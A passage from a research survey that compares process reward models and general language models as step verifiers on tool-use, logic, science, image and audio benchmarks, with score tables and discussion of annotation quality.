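| Claude-4.5-haiku | 58 | 92 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 85 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49 | 77 | 63 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34 | 65 | 49 |
| ToolPRM-Base, 4B | 63 | 52 | 57 |
| ToolPRM-CoT, 4B | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, 4B | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Llemma-7B PRM, trained on mathematics | 53 | 53 | 53 |

Specialised training with reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's overall score from 49.4% to 78.6%, above every general model in the test. Its lead over Claude-4.5-haiku is only 3.5 points, which is within sampling error for 445 test pairs. Four PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49.2% and 52.8%, no better than guessing.

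The specialised model looks less impressive on the new sources, where it scored 14 points higher than its untrained base but well below Claude and somewhat below GPT-5. Training improved the score about as much as switching to the untrained 14B model would have. The two verifiers trained by imitation did worse on the new sources than their base model, probably because they had picked up habits specific to BFCL and ToolSandbox.

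The specialised model's overall lead comes entirely from BFCL, where it scores 86.4% and GPT-5, Claude and Gemini-2.5-flash score between 40.8% and 45.9%. Without BFCL, all three general models are about eight points ahead of it. Their BFCL scores are hard to explain, because GPT-5 and Claude had helped to vet the pairs, yet as verifiers they chose the approved action less than half the time. Perhaps most BFCL pairs had split votes, or a change of prompt altered the models' answers. If many of the BFCL labels are wrong or arbitrary, a verifier trained on other BFCL pairs could learn their pattern, while a capable general model would score near chance. Having people relabel the 111 BFCL test pairs would not take long and could change the ranking.

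ToolPRMBench scores seem to predict practical usefulness. In a test of several verifiers, each choosing among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, those with higher ToolPRMBench scores brought larger improvements. Verifiers scoring below 50% often made the results worse.

### LSR-Ben: logic and science

*LSR-Ben* keeps the format of ProcessBench (written solutions, the task of finding the first error, and balanced F1) and changes mainly the subject, whereas agent tasks differ from mathematics in many ways at once. It has 3,595 solutions in nine subdomains of about 400 each. Four are sciences (biology, physics, chemistry and computer science), with questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. The other five are kinds of logical reasoning: deductive, inductive, abductive (finding the cause of an observation), analogical and mixed.

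Fifteen models wrote the solutions, which average 13.7 steps. Three annotators labelled each solution and gave reasons for any error they found. If they disagreed, each read the others' reasons and could change their label or argue back, for up to two rounds. The three agreed completely on 72% to 92% of the solutions that remained, depending on the subdomain. Agreement was measured after the discussion, so these figures are not comparable with ProcessBench's agreement rates. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, whereas ProcessBench used people with doctoral-level training.

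The table compares balanced F1 on ProcessBench with the averages for science and logic in LSR-Ben. The best guessing strategy would score only about 9 on solutions of this length.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Science | Logic | All nine subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 | 37.4 |
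| VersaPRM, 8B | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 73.6 | 30.8 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 75.7 | 39.8 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 80.1 | 59.9 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, with thinking | 84.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

The PRMs trained on mathematics lose most of their ability. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B drops by 47 points, mainly because it misses most errors. It locates about 18% of them on average, compared with 63% on ProcessBench, and only 2% on abductive problems. It still accepts most of the error-free solutions.

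Different annotators and longer solutions could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* tested the same PRM on MR-Ben, a single benchmark that covers several subjects. The PRM scored 55.5 on mathematics and averaged 28.2 across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

Missing knowledge seems to be only part of the explanation. In biology, 43.5% of the errors come from false background facts, and a model fine-tuned to check equations may be poor at detecting false claims about enzymes. The four best PRMs on LSR-Ben miss these errors most often. But the 72B mathematics PRM also locates only about 26% of the computational errors, which it should be good at finding. It seems to have trouble recognising even an arithmetic mistake when the surrounding text is about chemistry or physics.

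### PRMs trained on other kinds of reasoning

Training on data from outside mathematics helps a little. VersaPRM's training data came from fields such as physics, law and economics, and a language model judged each step. VersaPRM scores 34.1 on LSR-Ben, higher than every mathematics PRM of similar size but lower than the 72B one. It scores much higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in biology (44.3 to 22.9) and abductive reasoning (40.0 to 3.9), but lower in physics, chemistry and deductive reasoning.

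VersaPRM also benefited somewhat from its thresholds, which the LSR-Ben team tuned on 40 labelled solutions per subdomain. The Qwen PRMs kept their usual cut-off and might have found more errors with a stricter one. Universal-PRM-7B is the fairer comparison because its thresholds were tuned in the same way as VersaPRM's, and VersaPRM leads it by 5.4 points.

Planning puzzles are another source of training data. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli) generated almost a million labelled steps from puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Software can work out exactly whether a move is legal, leads to a dead end or lies on a shortest route to the goal. Each move can therefore be given one of five rewards, from 0 for an illegal move to 1 for an optimal one, without an annotator or a language model.

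They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on these steps. Its score on a type of puzzle held out of training rose from 17.3 to 90.3, so it clearly learned to check plans. Its performance in other subjects improved much less. Its average on the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben rose from 28.2 to 31.8, and on LSR-Ben the fine-tuned model (PDDL in the table) scores 2.3 points higher than the original. The LSR-Ben gain alone could be chance, but it is consistent with the MR-Ben gain. Weaker PRMs gained more. Adding the puzzles raised the score of a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data from 4.6 to 18.4 on the non-mathematical parts of MR-Ben, which is still low.

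### General models pull ahead

The best general model in the LSR-Ben comparison leads the best PRM by about six points on ProcessBench and by 27 on LSR-Ben. Qwen3-8B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but was not trained as a verifier, is about level with it on ProcessBench when reasoning at length and leads it by 13 points on LSR-Ben. Qwen3-8B belongs to a newer generation, which may explain some of its lead. A small verifier trained on mathematics can substitute well for a large general model on mathematics, but these results do not support using one for other tasks.

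Longer reasoning doesn't make up for a small model's weaknesses on LSR-Ben. Thinking for longer lets a model recheck a calculation but doesn't supply facts it never learned. Thinking raises Qwen3-4B's score by 19.5 points on ProcessBench but by only 3.2 on LSR-Ben, where its score on abductive problems falls from 19.0 to 5.8. GPT-5.5 gains 7.4 points on ProcessBench and 8.8 on LSR-Ben.

*LSR-Ben* concludes that general models tend to flag too much and PRMs too little. The clearest example of flagging too much is GPT-5.5 without thinking, which flags a step before the one the annotators marked in 42% of flawed solutions, compared with 17% for the 72B PRM. Some of those early flags may be right, because annotators with a bachelor's degree could easily miss a subtle error that a frontier model notices. An expert review of a few dozen early flags would show whether GPT-5.5 is flagging correct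 steps or the annotators missed errors.

### Images and sound

Benchmarks for images and sound also include perception errors, in which a step reasons correctly from something the model misread or misheard. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions to problems with pictures. Thirteen annotators each labelled about 690 steps a day for three days, and the researchers reviewed about a tenth of each batch. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to label 23,497 steps of reasoning about recordings. People then spot-checked the solutions on which the models agreed and relabelled those on which they differed, which saves work but leaves most of the models' shared mistakes in place. About a third of the wrong steps in the audio set are mistaken about whether a sound is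 present, and fewer than a tenth are errors of pure reasoning. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that misreading the picture is also the main source of wrong steps in VisualProcessBench. Its 7B verifier compares a solution's claims about the picture with a separately extracted list of facts. It scores 67.5, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.1, so a small verifier can match a large general model outside pure text when its training targets the main source of error. *VRPRM* (2025) reports 69.2 for a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging.
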